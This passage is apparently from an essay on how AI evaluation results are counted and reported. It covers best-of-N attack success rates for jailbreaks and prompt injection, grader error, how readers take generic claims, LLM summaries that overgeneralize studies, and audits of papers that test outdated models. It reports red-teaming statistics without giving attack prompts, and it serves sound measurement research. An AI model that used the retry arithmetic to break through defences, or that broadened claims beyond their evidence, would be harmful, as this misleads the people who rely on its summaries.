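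| One prompt in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the share of prompts that work within $K$ attempts is highest when every prompt is equally likely to work. Any unevenness lowers this share, because further attempts add nothing for prompts that never work or have already worked.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, show this unevenness. The security firm Gray Swan tested it for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some targets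 must therefore have been much harder to break than others.

The number of attempts also affects how well a test separates two models. Suppose every prompt works 1% of the time on one model and 5% of the time on another. Their scores are 14% and 54% within 15 attempts, but 98% and 100% within 392. Kaur makes the general point that a test's value as evidence depends on how differently safe and unsafe models perform on it. An attack that works 90% of the time on both kinds of model is very effective, but its result doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have.

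### When 392 attempts met one

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it usually means the share of harmful goals for which the attacker succeeded, so it depends on how many tries each goal allowed. Their threat model, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over harmful goals, makes the difference explicit. If $s$ is 1 for a reply that is truly harmful and 0 otherwise, the rates for one attempt and for $K$ attempts estimate

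$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P))=1\big], \qquad \alpha_K = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k \le K}\, s(L(P)_k)=1\Big].$$

They set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported figures accurately measure those quantities.

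A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues did not meet the first condition. It reported that a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model released that year, compared with 31% for an older method. For each goal, the researchers collected 392 replies with the new method, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. They collected only one reply with the older method. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, so the extra attempts could explain much of the gap.

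That leaves open whether the new method is better, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest how to settle it. The older method had produced 500 successive versions of each prompt, but Huang and colleagues tested only the last. Testing 392 of them would have given both methods the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the experiment with 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose substantially under the more random ones. Many prompts had become less likely to work, but others had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which was enough to produce successes over 49 attempts. The more random settings mostly did not make the model less safe on a typical attempt, though a reader who saw only the rate for 49 attempts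 would conclude that they did.

They then looked at the large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per goal but the unmodified prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified prompts had succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each, and for 83% of them at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that an elaborate method works should first show that it beats repeating the unmodified prompt.

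These models are old, so their success rates don't show how current models behave. The counting mistake would be the same for any model whose replies vary.

Even a named counting rule may be ambiguous. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rate that counts a goal as achieved if any of the attacks on it works. The paper on GPTFuzzer, a tool for generating jailbreaks, uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best attack over all goals. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 10%. The single best attack's rate may also be too high if the testers pick that attack using the same prompts they report its score on, because some attacks will do well on those prompts by luck.

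### Grader error over many attempts

Two rates can follow the same rule and still differ only because their graders differ, like the 46% and 60% for two equally safe systems in the first section. In a more extreme published case, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two older Claude models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite these results, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, for one attack on both models. A judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

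A judge's false positives inflate the success rate more when each prompt gets more attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent. With one attempt per prompt, the measured attack success rate against a perfectly safe model would be 1%. If one flagged reply is enough to count as a success, the rate rises to about 40% with 50 attempts and 98% with 392. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads one reply will tend to misread similar ones, and this would lower the figures. Even so, a judge that is accurate enough for single attempts may be useless for a best-of-392 test.

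The prompts can also cause false successes. Only one of Chu and colleagues' ten political prompts was a clear violation. Most ask whether the model *can* do something, such as help write campaign posts, without giving any details of the campaign. Llama 3, another Meta model, answered one of them by asking for more information. A judge that treats a willing reply as compliance counts this as a success, although the reply contains nothing that the policy forbids. The 83% result comes from the same collection of 160 prompts, so some of its successes may be harmless too. Comparisons between subjects have a similar weakness, since a higher success rate for adult content than for crime may mean only that the adult prompts were milder.

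### Two prompt-injection figures for GPT-6 Astra

Reports on current models also contain rates with different counting rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two figures for how well the model resists prompt injections hidden in outside content. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts works was 8.5%, averaged over scenarios.

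A reader who subtracts 99.79% from 100% gets a failure rate of 0.21%, about a fortieth of 8.5%. The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If attempts are independent, a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts requires an average success rate of at least

$$1-(1-0.085)^{1/15} \approx 0.59\%$$

per attempt. This is nearly three times 0.21%, so the Gray Swan attacks were also more effective against Astra than those in the company's own test. Neither figure is the chance that Astra will fail when it reads an ordinary web page, because both tests contain only attacks.

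Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of individual attempts, so Gemini's 8.5% is not comparable to Astra's 8.5%, which allows 15 attempts. Success rates also depend on the strength of the attacks. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the contest but on 4.7% of single attempts in Gray Swan's test with strong attacks.

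Results for three earlier OpenAI models show how a ranking can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rates in OpenAI's own test. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes their success rates within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | OpenAI's own test, average | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts, from Schneier | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts, from OpenAI |
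|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | – | 8.5% |

Luna is the safest of the three GPT-5.6 models in the first column and the least safe in the second. The counting rule alone could cause this if Luna's failures were spread thinly over many scenarios and Sol's were concentrated in a few, because repeated attempts would then worsen Luna's score more. But the two tests also used different attacks, and these figures don't show whether the counting rule, the attacks or both changed the ranking.

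The two Gray Swan figures for Sol differ although both allow 15 attempts. A different selection of attacks, a later version of the model or different safeguards could explain the difference. Stating the number of attempts helps, but readers would also need to know these other conditions to compare the figures.

A comparison can still be valid when the number of attempts differs. Schneier's figures include an attack success rate of 3.1% for a single attempt on Sol and 2.0% within 15 attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Extra attempts can only help an attacker, so Sol's rate within 15 attempts on the same test must be at least 3.1%, which makes Opus 5 more resistant on that test. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the winning method had the extra attempts, so they may explain its win.

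### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied strict counting to correct answers. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with four variants of one task. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

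If $c$ of the six replies are correct, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A model with five correct replies out of six scores 83% on a single try, but 5/15, or 33%, if all four replies drawn from the six must be correct. If one correct reply in four is enough, it scores 100%. The strictest measure is the chance that all 16 replies to a family of four prompts are correct, which the researchers calculate by multiplying the results for the four prompts.

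| Model | One try | Same prompt, four out of four | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on one try and averaged 86% on whole families. Most of the drop comes from requiring success on four different prompts, while repeating the same prompt lowers their scores only slightly. A model that always gave the same answers and got 97% of prompts right would complete only about 89% of families if its errors were spread randomly across prompts. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half to prompts where its answers varied.

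The lenient rule, which requires only one correct reply, hides failures that show up under the strict rule, which requires every reply to be correct. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna had a 98.5% chance of at least one correct reply out of 16 in a family, and a 25.6% chance of all 16 being correct. "The model can solve almost all of these tasks" and "the model fails on most of these tasks" would both be defensible descriptions of the same replies.

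None of these figures estimates how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. The researchers kept only prompts on which at least one model in a test panel had failed. They also counted refusals as errors, which lowered the family score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%. They have no human score under the strict rule, because people answered only one prompt per family, once each. People were right 91% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get all four variants right in only 68% of families, even with a single try at each.

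### Which count suits which decision

For ordinary use, the average is usually the right quantity. A hospital estimating how many bad replies to expect in a month doesn't need to know whether the failures come from a few prompts or from many. Sending each test prompt once, under the settings users will have, estimates the same average as repeated attempts do. One attempt per prompt can't provide a rate within 15 attempts, because the three invented models in the first table would look alike.

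If an attacker can retry and needs only one success, the average success rate greatly understates the risk. The relevant measure is the chance of at least one success within the number of attempts the attacker can make. A company that blocks accounts after five suspicious requests has reason to use a smaller number than one whose model anybody can download and run. Without a set number of attempts, there is no natural worst case to report, because as attempts increase, the rate approaches the share of prompts that have any chance of working, which for some models may be all of them.

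The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. Someone who wants a working recipe for a poison may be unable to tell the one correct answer from 391 wrong ones. In Huang and colleagues' test, the scoring program identified the successes, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that it did almost as well as the judge. That result may not hold for tasks where recognizing a right answer takes expertise. On the other hand, a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first, and the formula for independent attempts would then underestimate the attacker's chance of success. OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that adapt in this way, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget.

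With prompt injection, the number of attempts depends on what the agent reads. If each hostile email has a 0.2% chance of taking over an assistant, an assistant that reads 300 of them in a year has about a 45% chance of being taken over at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

For automated work, the strict rule fits if nobody checks the intermediate steps. A process with 20 steps, each of which goes right 98% of the time, finishes without an error only 67% of the time. The 16 replies in *Humanity's First Exam* are a convenient standard, but a company should use the number of steps in its own process. If a program can check each result and retry after a mistake, as with a machine-checkable mathematical proof, one success in many attempts may be enough for the user.

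## Experiments on how readers take general claims

Stating a figure with its set and counting rule takes a long sentence, which people may shorten when they repeat it. "An attack worked within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios" can become "the model resists prompt injection", a generic claim with no number, set or date. Psychologists have tested how readers interpret such claims, but they used findings about people and medicines, not AI systems.

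### Generic claims in psychology articles

In a 2019 study, DeJesus, Callanan, Solis and Gelman looked for generic statements of results, such as "group discussion improves lie detection", in the titles, abstracts and other short summaries of 1,149 articles from 11 psychology journals.

Sources disagree about how many articles contained at least one general claim, but the correct figure is 89%. *Recently in the sister blog* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, reprints a summary of the study with that number, and *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) puts it at almost 90%. *How scientists communicate* (2020), an article for general readers by DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman, three of the study's four authors, gives 79%. This is probably a slip, since the same passage also gives two incompatible percentages for abstracts, 16% and 87%.

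The 89% is the share of articles that contained at least one generic sentence. But on average, generic sentences made up 16% of the sentences that the researchers could classify in an abstract, and 40% of those in the shorter "highlights".

Studies with more participants were no more likely to contain generics, so readers can't infer from broad wording that the evidence is broad. In 73% of the articles, the authors did not mention the participants' race.

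The researchers then showed summaries of findings to 1,578 online workers and undergraduates. Readers judged a finding more important when it was stated generically ("people with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information") than when it was qualified with "some people" and "under certain circumstances". Generic wording made readers think a finding applied more widely in only some of the experiments.

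When only the tense changed, four of the experiments found no difference in importance between "improves" and "improved", according to Clelland and Haigh. A difference appeared when readers saw both versions together and had to choose the more important one. People who read a report see only one version, so the four experiments are closer to ordinary reading.

### True of a few, taken as nearly all

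Generic claims are also risky in a report because readers may assume they cover more cases than they do. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman studied this in 2010 with invented animals called lorches, about which nobody could have prior knowledge. Participants often accepted "lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them. But people who were given the sentence and asked how many lorches had purple feathers answered over 90% on average. "Most lorches have purple feathers" did not produce this mismatch.

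The mismatch can distort a finding even if everyone who repeats it is honest. If a tester accepts "the model leaks private data" because of a few replies, a colleague who hears only that sentence may conclude that the model does it almost every time.

Clelland and Haigh looked for similar effects in real news. They took 18 headlines about health research, such as "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients", and wrote two variants of each, one with "helped" and one with "helps some". Each of 101 adults saw every headline in one of its three versions, rated how important the finding was, and estimated what percentage of the group in the headline would benefit.

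| Wording | Average estimate of who benefits | Importance, from 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| "helps patients" | 54.2% | 5.43 |
| "helped patients" | 55.0% | 5.54 |
| "helps some patients" | 50.0% | 5.27 |

"Some" lowered the estimate by about four points, and the past tense made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for the effect of the past tense, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 1.4 points lower to 2.9 points higher, which rules out a large reduction.

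The headline results suggest that many readers will not take "most prompts were refused" as a claim about only one test on one day, though its writer may think the past tense limits it that way.

The estimates of around 54% are far below the 90% for lorches. A likely reason is that people know medical treatments fail for some patients, but know nothing about lorches. If so, someone who has never used a particular AI system may read a general claim about it more as readers took the claims about lorches, and someone who uses it every day more as they took the headlines.

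### Laypeople, specialists and chatbots

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how different groups interpret the same sentences. They used 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles, nine in psychology and nine in biomedicine. Each had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version, and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests that".

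The 432 participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts, who had a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Everyone rated all 18 conclusions, six in each wording. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through their public websites.

The three ratings, for generality, credibility and impact, used five-point scales. The generality scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people", so it comes close to measuring whether a reader takes a claim to be about the tested set or a much wider population. Impact meant how likely the participant was to read more about the finding, share it or use it. The table gives the average change from the generic version, with the chatbots' responses included.

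| Rating | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

All six changes are statistically significant, but only the two for generality are more than a small fraction of a point. The generality ratings could reflect either what readers think a sentence asserts or what they believe themselves. A person may rate "statins reduce the risk" as a claim about everyone while doubting that it is true of everyone. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not fully separate the two.

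The groups differed as well. This table shows how far each one's ratings were from those of laypeople, across all three wordings.

| Group | Generality | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Specialists also responded more to the wording than laypeople did. Switching from generic to past tense lowered psychologists' generality ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more. Combined with the overall average, these figures imply a drop of about a quarter of a point for laypeople, nearly three quarters for psychologists, and almost nothing for the two chatbots. The small drop for laypeople roughly matches the headline study, where the past tense had no detectable effect.

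The results suggest that specialists care more about wording than laypeople do. If specialists silently added the usual limits of a study, "reduce" and "reduced" should mean much the same to them. Peters and colleagues suggest that specialists are instead more alert to overreach in their own field. About 40 participants had advanced degrees in other subjects, and their overall generality ratings did not differ significantly from laypeople's, which fits that explanation, although the group was small. The researchers did not measure how familiar people were with each finding, so knowledge of statins, for example, may account for some of the difference between specialists and laypeople.

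This gap could easily mislead a team that tests an AI model. If colleagues read a draft sentence narrowly, the team might assume that a hospital manager will too.

The sentences in these experiments were about people, treatments and imaginary animals, so applying the results to AI evaluations assumes that readers interpret claims about AI similarly. In both cases, readers see a broad claim without seeing the sample behind it. But a hosted model, unlike a statin, may have changed since it was tested, and none of these experiments asked readers how long they expected a finding to stay true.

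### Does careful wording make a finding less persuasive?

A writer who accepts all this might still prefer the generic sentence, worrying that a narrower one would sound weak. How well the evidence supports that worry depends on how the writer narrows the claim.

The past tense had almost no downside. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, it slightly raised credibility and slightly lowered impact. The gain in credibility seems to have come mainly from specialists. Compared with laypeople, the change was 0.11 points more favorable among psychologists and 0.24 points more favorable among biomedical researchers, which implies a change close to zero for laypeople. In the headline study, importance was no lower with "helped" than with "helps".

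Hedges lowered credibility by 0.14 points on the five-point scale. This average combines "might" with "the study suggests that", and readers may feel differently about the two. When the researchers asked which wording would best report a statistically significant effect of medium size, 64% of the human participants picked "this study suggests", 16% picked the past tense, and 6% picked the generic. Many disliked "might", and one wrote that a person "doesn't need any study at all to say that". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its responses.

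Adding "some" to health headlines lowered their importance ratings by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 7. Part of that drop is appropriate, because a treatment that helps some patients is less important than one that helps them all. A writer has no good reason to want a higher rating for a generic headline if it comes only from readers overestimating how many people benefit.

An evaluation report can narrow a claim by giving a count instead of using a hedge or a vague word like "some". "The model refused 350 of the 500 prompts in our file" is both more limited and more definite than "the model refuses harmful requests". Neither of these studies tested a wording with a count, so the penalty for "might" is a poor guide to how readers would respond to one. The participants also only gave ratings, and Clelland and Haigh point out that their study can't show whether wording changes what people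 do, such as whether they accept a medicine.

### What happens when a language model writes the summary

Many readers will see a finding only in a chatbot's summary. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how well such summaries preserve the scope of the original claims. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

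The researchers classified a text's conclusion as broad if the text stated at least one result in generic form, in the present tense or as a recommendation. They checked only whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether the source's claims were justified.

Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion. One trial had found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

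The next table covers the newer models' summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of those abstracts already had a broad conclusion, so a model could broaden the conclusions of only the other 80. The percentages here are out of those 80, while the paper gives its rates out of 100.

| Model | Widened after a simple request | Widened after a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) |
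| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) |

The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times as likely as the originals to have a broad conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio, which grows much faster than a ratio of shares when the shares are high. With the simple request, the share of texts with a broad conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, which is about four and a half times as high.

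Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in five of the six models on which Peters and Chin-Yee tested it, and reduced it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and overall it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind. They tested only one such prompt, so the result does not show that every request for accuracy would backfire. An instruction to keep the sample, the dose and the past tense might work better, because it specifies what to keep.

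Reducing the randomness of the replies was a more reliable remedy. At a temperature of zero, the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Ordinary chatbot users often can't change this setting.

Human summarizers did better than the language models in the study's one comparison of the two. It used 100 medical articles that medical experts had summarized for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not contain broad conclusions significantly more often than the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The models might have looked better in a comparison with university press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate.

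Some of this broadening may matter little to readers. The researchers counted a summary as broader if it changed "was associated" to "is associated", but lay readers in the headline study hardly distinguished the tenses. Omitting the dose or the comparison group matters more, because readers can't recover those details from the summary. A summary of an evaluation result could likewise omit details such as the number of attempts, the model's settings and the date, and still read well.

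The newest of the ten models dates from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. In the study, newer models as a group overgeneralized more, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 later gave high ratings to research conclusions, which suggests that a tendency to read findings broadly persisted in those models, though rating a sentence is not the same task as summarizing an article.

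A second model checking the summary may miss the error. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, included tasks in which models verified claims against a paper. Leading models of the time often marked overstated claims as fully supported because they gave too little weight to the qualifiers and caveats in the source.

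## Audits of published papers: claims about all models from a few

Journalists and chatbots broaden findings, and researchers often do too in their own abstracts. They test a few models, then draw a conclusion about "AI" or "large language models" as a whole. Such a conclusion is a class-level claim.

### The tested models are a sample too

Suppose a team tests six models on reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in January 2026 and publishes the results in September. The pass mark is 75%. The models and scores are invented.

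| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | March 2023 | 38% |
| Birch 2 | February 2024 | 47% |
| Cedar 3 | May 2024 | 61% |
| Cedar 3 Mini | July 2024 | 52% |
| Dogwood 2 | December 2024 | 66% |
| Elm 4 | February 2025 | 70% |

"All tested models failed" is true of this list. If the six models were independent random draws from all the models available in January 2026, the method behind the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 39% on the share of models that pass. That bound would support the claim that most models fail, but not the claim that no model passes.

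The same developer made Cedar 3 and Cedar 3 Mini, probably with much the same data and methods, so if one fails, the other probably will too. Counting the pair as one model raises the bound to 45%.

The models weren't chosen at random either. Teams tend to pick models they already have access to, can afford, or know from earlier papers. The newest model tested was 11 months old at the time and 19 months old when the paper came out. Failures among models from 2023 to early 2025 don't limit how many later models could pass. The scores suggest that a newer model might pass, since each full-size model did better than the one before and the best fell only five points short of passing.

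Benchmark scores can shift a lot in a short time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a version meant to be harder. The newer models scored markedly higher despite the harder test, but we can't tell from the overall scores how much of the gain came from test questions leaking into training data.

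A claim about models, like a claim about prompts, needs a weighting. Someone estimating how many patients get bad advice today should weight each model by how much patients use it. A hospital manager needs results for the one model the hospital might buy. "AI cannot read electrocardiograms" means that no model can, so the most informative test would use the best available model with its best settings. The team did not test that setup.

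Rogers and Luccioni (2024) point out in *Position* that researchers use "large language model" without a shared definition. They propose that the term cover models that can generate text, have learned from a large amount of it (they suggest at least a billion word pieces for English), and can be reused for other tasks. BERT, a Google model from 2018, meets these criteria. So do simple tables of how often word sequences occur, if they come from a large enough collection of books, though hardly anyone who writes "language models fail at diagnosis" means to include them.

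### How often abstracts generalize to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conducted the largest audit of such claims, *Frontier Lag*, which they posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 met their criteria, which required a numerical result from testing at least one named language model on an applied task. The audit focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and puts the remaining papers in an "other" category. They estimate from a sample of records the search missed that it found about 60% of the relevant papers in two closely related topics.

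A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and recorded whether the conclusion was about the tested models or about AI as a class. Gringras and Salahshoor also labeled a sample, without seeing each other's answers. Their agreement on this question was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another language model settled their disagreements under Gringras's direction, although the original plan called for an independent third reviewer.

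DeepSeek labeled about 42% of the abstracts as class-level. In the papers that people had also labeled, it caught about three quarters of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. The formula for grader error from the first section, solved for the true share, gives a rough correction:

$$\alpha \approx \frac{0.42-0.05}{0.75-0.05} \approx 0.53.$$

Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate correction and estimated that 52.5% of abstracts make class-level claims (95% interval: 47.3% to 57.9%). A direct count in the 231 papers with settled human labels gives 53.2%. The estimate would be 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's, so "about half" is a fair summary.

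The odds that an abstract makes a class-level claim rose by 23% with each year of publication (95% interval 19% to 27%), which would raise a 50% share to about 55% in a year. The share also rose in the human labels, from 42.4% of papers published in 2022 to 2024 to 59.9% of those from 2025 and 2026.

The 52.5% includes justified claims as well as unjustified ones. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a paper that tests twenty leading models from many developers counts the same as one that tests a single weak model.

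The paper's hypotheses and analysis plan were registered publicly before it was posted, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because of its result. Under the plan, a share of class-level claims below 5% would count as evidence against the paper's thesis. The share was far above 5%, but that threshold was so low that passing it gives the thesis little support.

They also list several departures from the plan. They replaced the planned extraction model, GPT-5.4 mini, with DeepSeek, partly because it was much cheaper. The two coders' agreement on each paper's main model was 0.68, below the required 0.80. The plan called for a halt at that point, but Gringras and Salahshoor instead used a mechanical rule that picks the most capable model each paper tested. This problem affects the 52.5% much less than it affects their estimates of how old or weak the tested models were.

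### How far the tested models trailed the best

Gringras and Salahshoor measured that distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test, minus the score of the best model in the paper.

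The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with enough data to calculate one. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap widened by 4.07 points per year of publication (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year, so researchers moved to better models, but more slowly than developers released them.

The size of the gap depends heavily on assumptions about when researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, the main analysis assumes the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. It also treats "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5, an early model much weaker than later ones.

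| Papers and assumptions | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Undated tests took place at publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place 180 days earlier (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model | 3.52 |
| 180 days, and "ChatGPT" means the best model it then offered | 2.21 |

The assumption behind the last row is probably too generous. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 papers whose abstracts mentioned only "ChatGPT" but whose full text named a version. Assuming that these papers tested GPT-3.5 overstated the gap in 119 of them and was correct for the other 70. Using the named versions instead left the overall median at 10.45.

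The 746 dated papers require no guess about timing, but they aren't typical. For example, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. The evidence that papers usually test models weaker than the best is strong, but the median gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Gringras and Salahshoor concede that a gap above zero is unsurprising, because a paper can test the best public model but hardly ever a better one.

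At least 33 papers from 2026 tested no model better than GPT-3.5. Four model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama) supplied the main model in 86.7% of the papers where the audit could identify one. A review that counts a hundred papers on "AI" may therefore be counting repeated tests of a few related models.

None of this shows that a paper's result would change on a newer model, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests. A model that scores ten points higher on a general index may still fail at reading electrocardiograms. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20.

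Their strictest measure comes closest to counting unsupported claims. A paper meets it if its best model was at least 12 points behind, the test or its description fell short on reasoning, tools or other aids, and the abstract made a class-level claim without a comparison with human performance. In the fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers (790 of 8,921) met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison is enough to meet the last condition.

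*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), a separate audit of 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, found a similar lag, measured in time rather than ability. On average, the newest model a study named had been out for about four months when the study was published in early 2023, and about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was inevitable, since ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start.

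The lag was worst in randomized trials, which doctors usually trust most. Among trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints, and half gave too little information to identify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag in trials to the choice of models rather than to slow research, because trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. But there were only 22 such trials, and slow research may still explain part of the lag, since a trial that began in 2023 with a current model and took three years would count as a trial of a discontinued family.

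### Missing settings and hand-picked questions

Even a long list of models may contain results that nobody can compare. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a reporting format, collects more than 100,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. These results cover 49,865 of the about 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, or 1.4%. "All models on this benchmark" therefore means only the models that somebody chose to run, which is about 79 for the average benchmark.

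Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure for the basic settings that another tester would need to repeat the run. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum length of a reply was missing in 95.6%, and the setting for randomness in 93.9%. For 180 pairs, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published their settings in places the collection doesn't cover.

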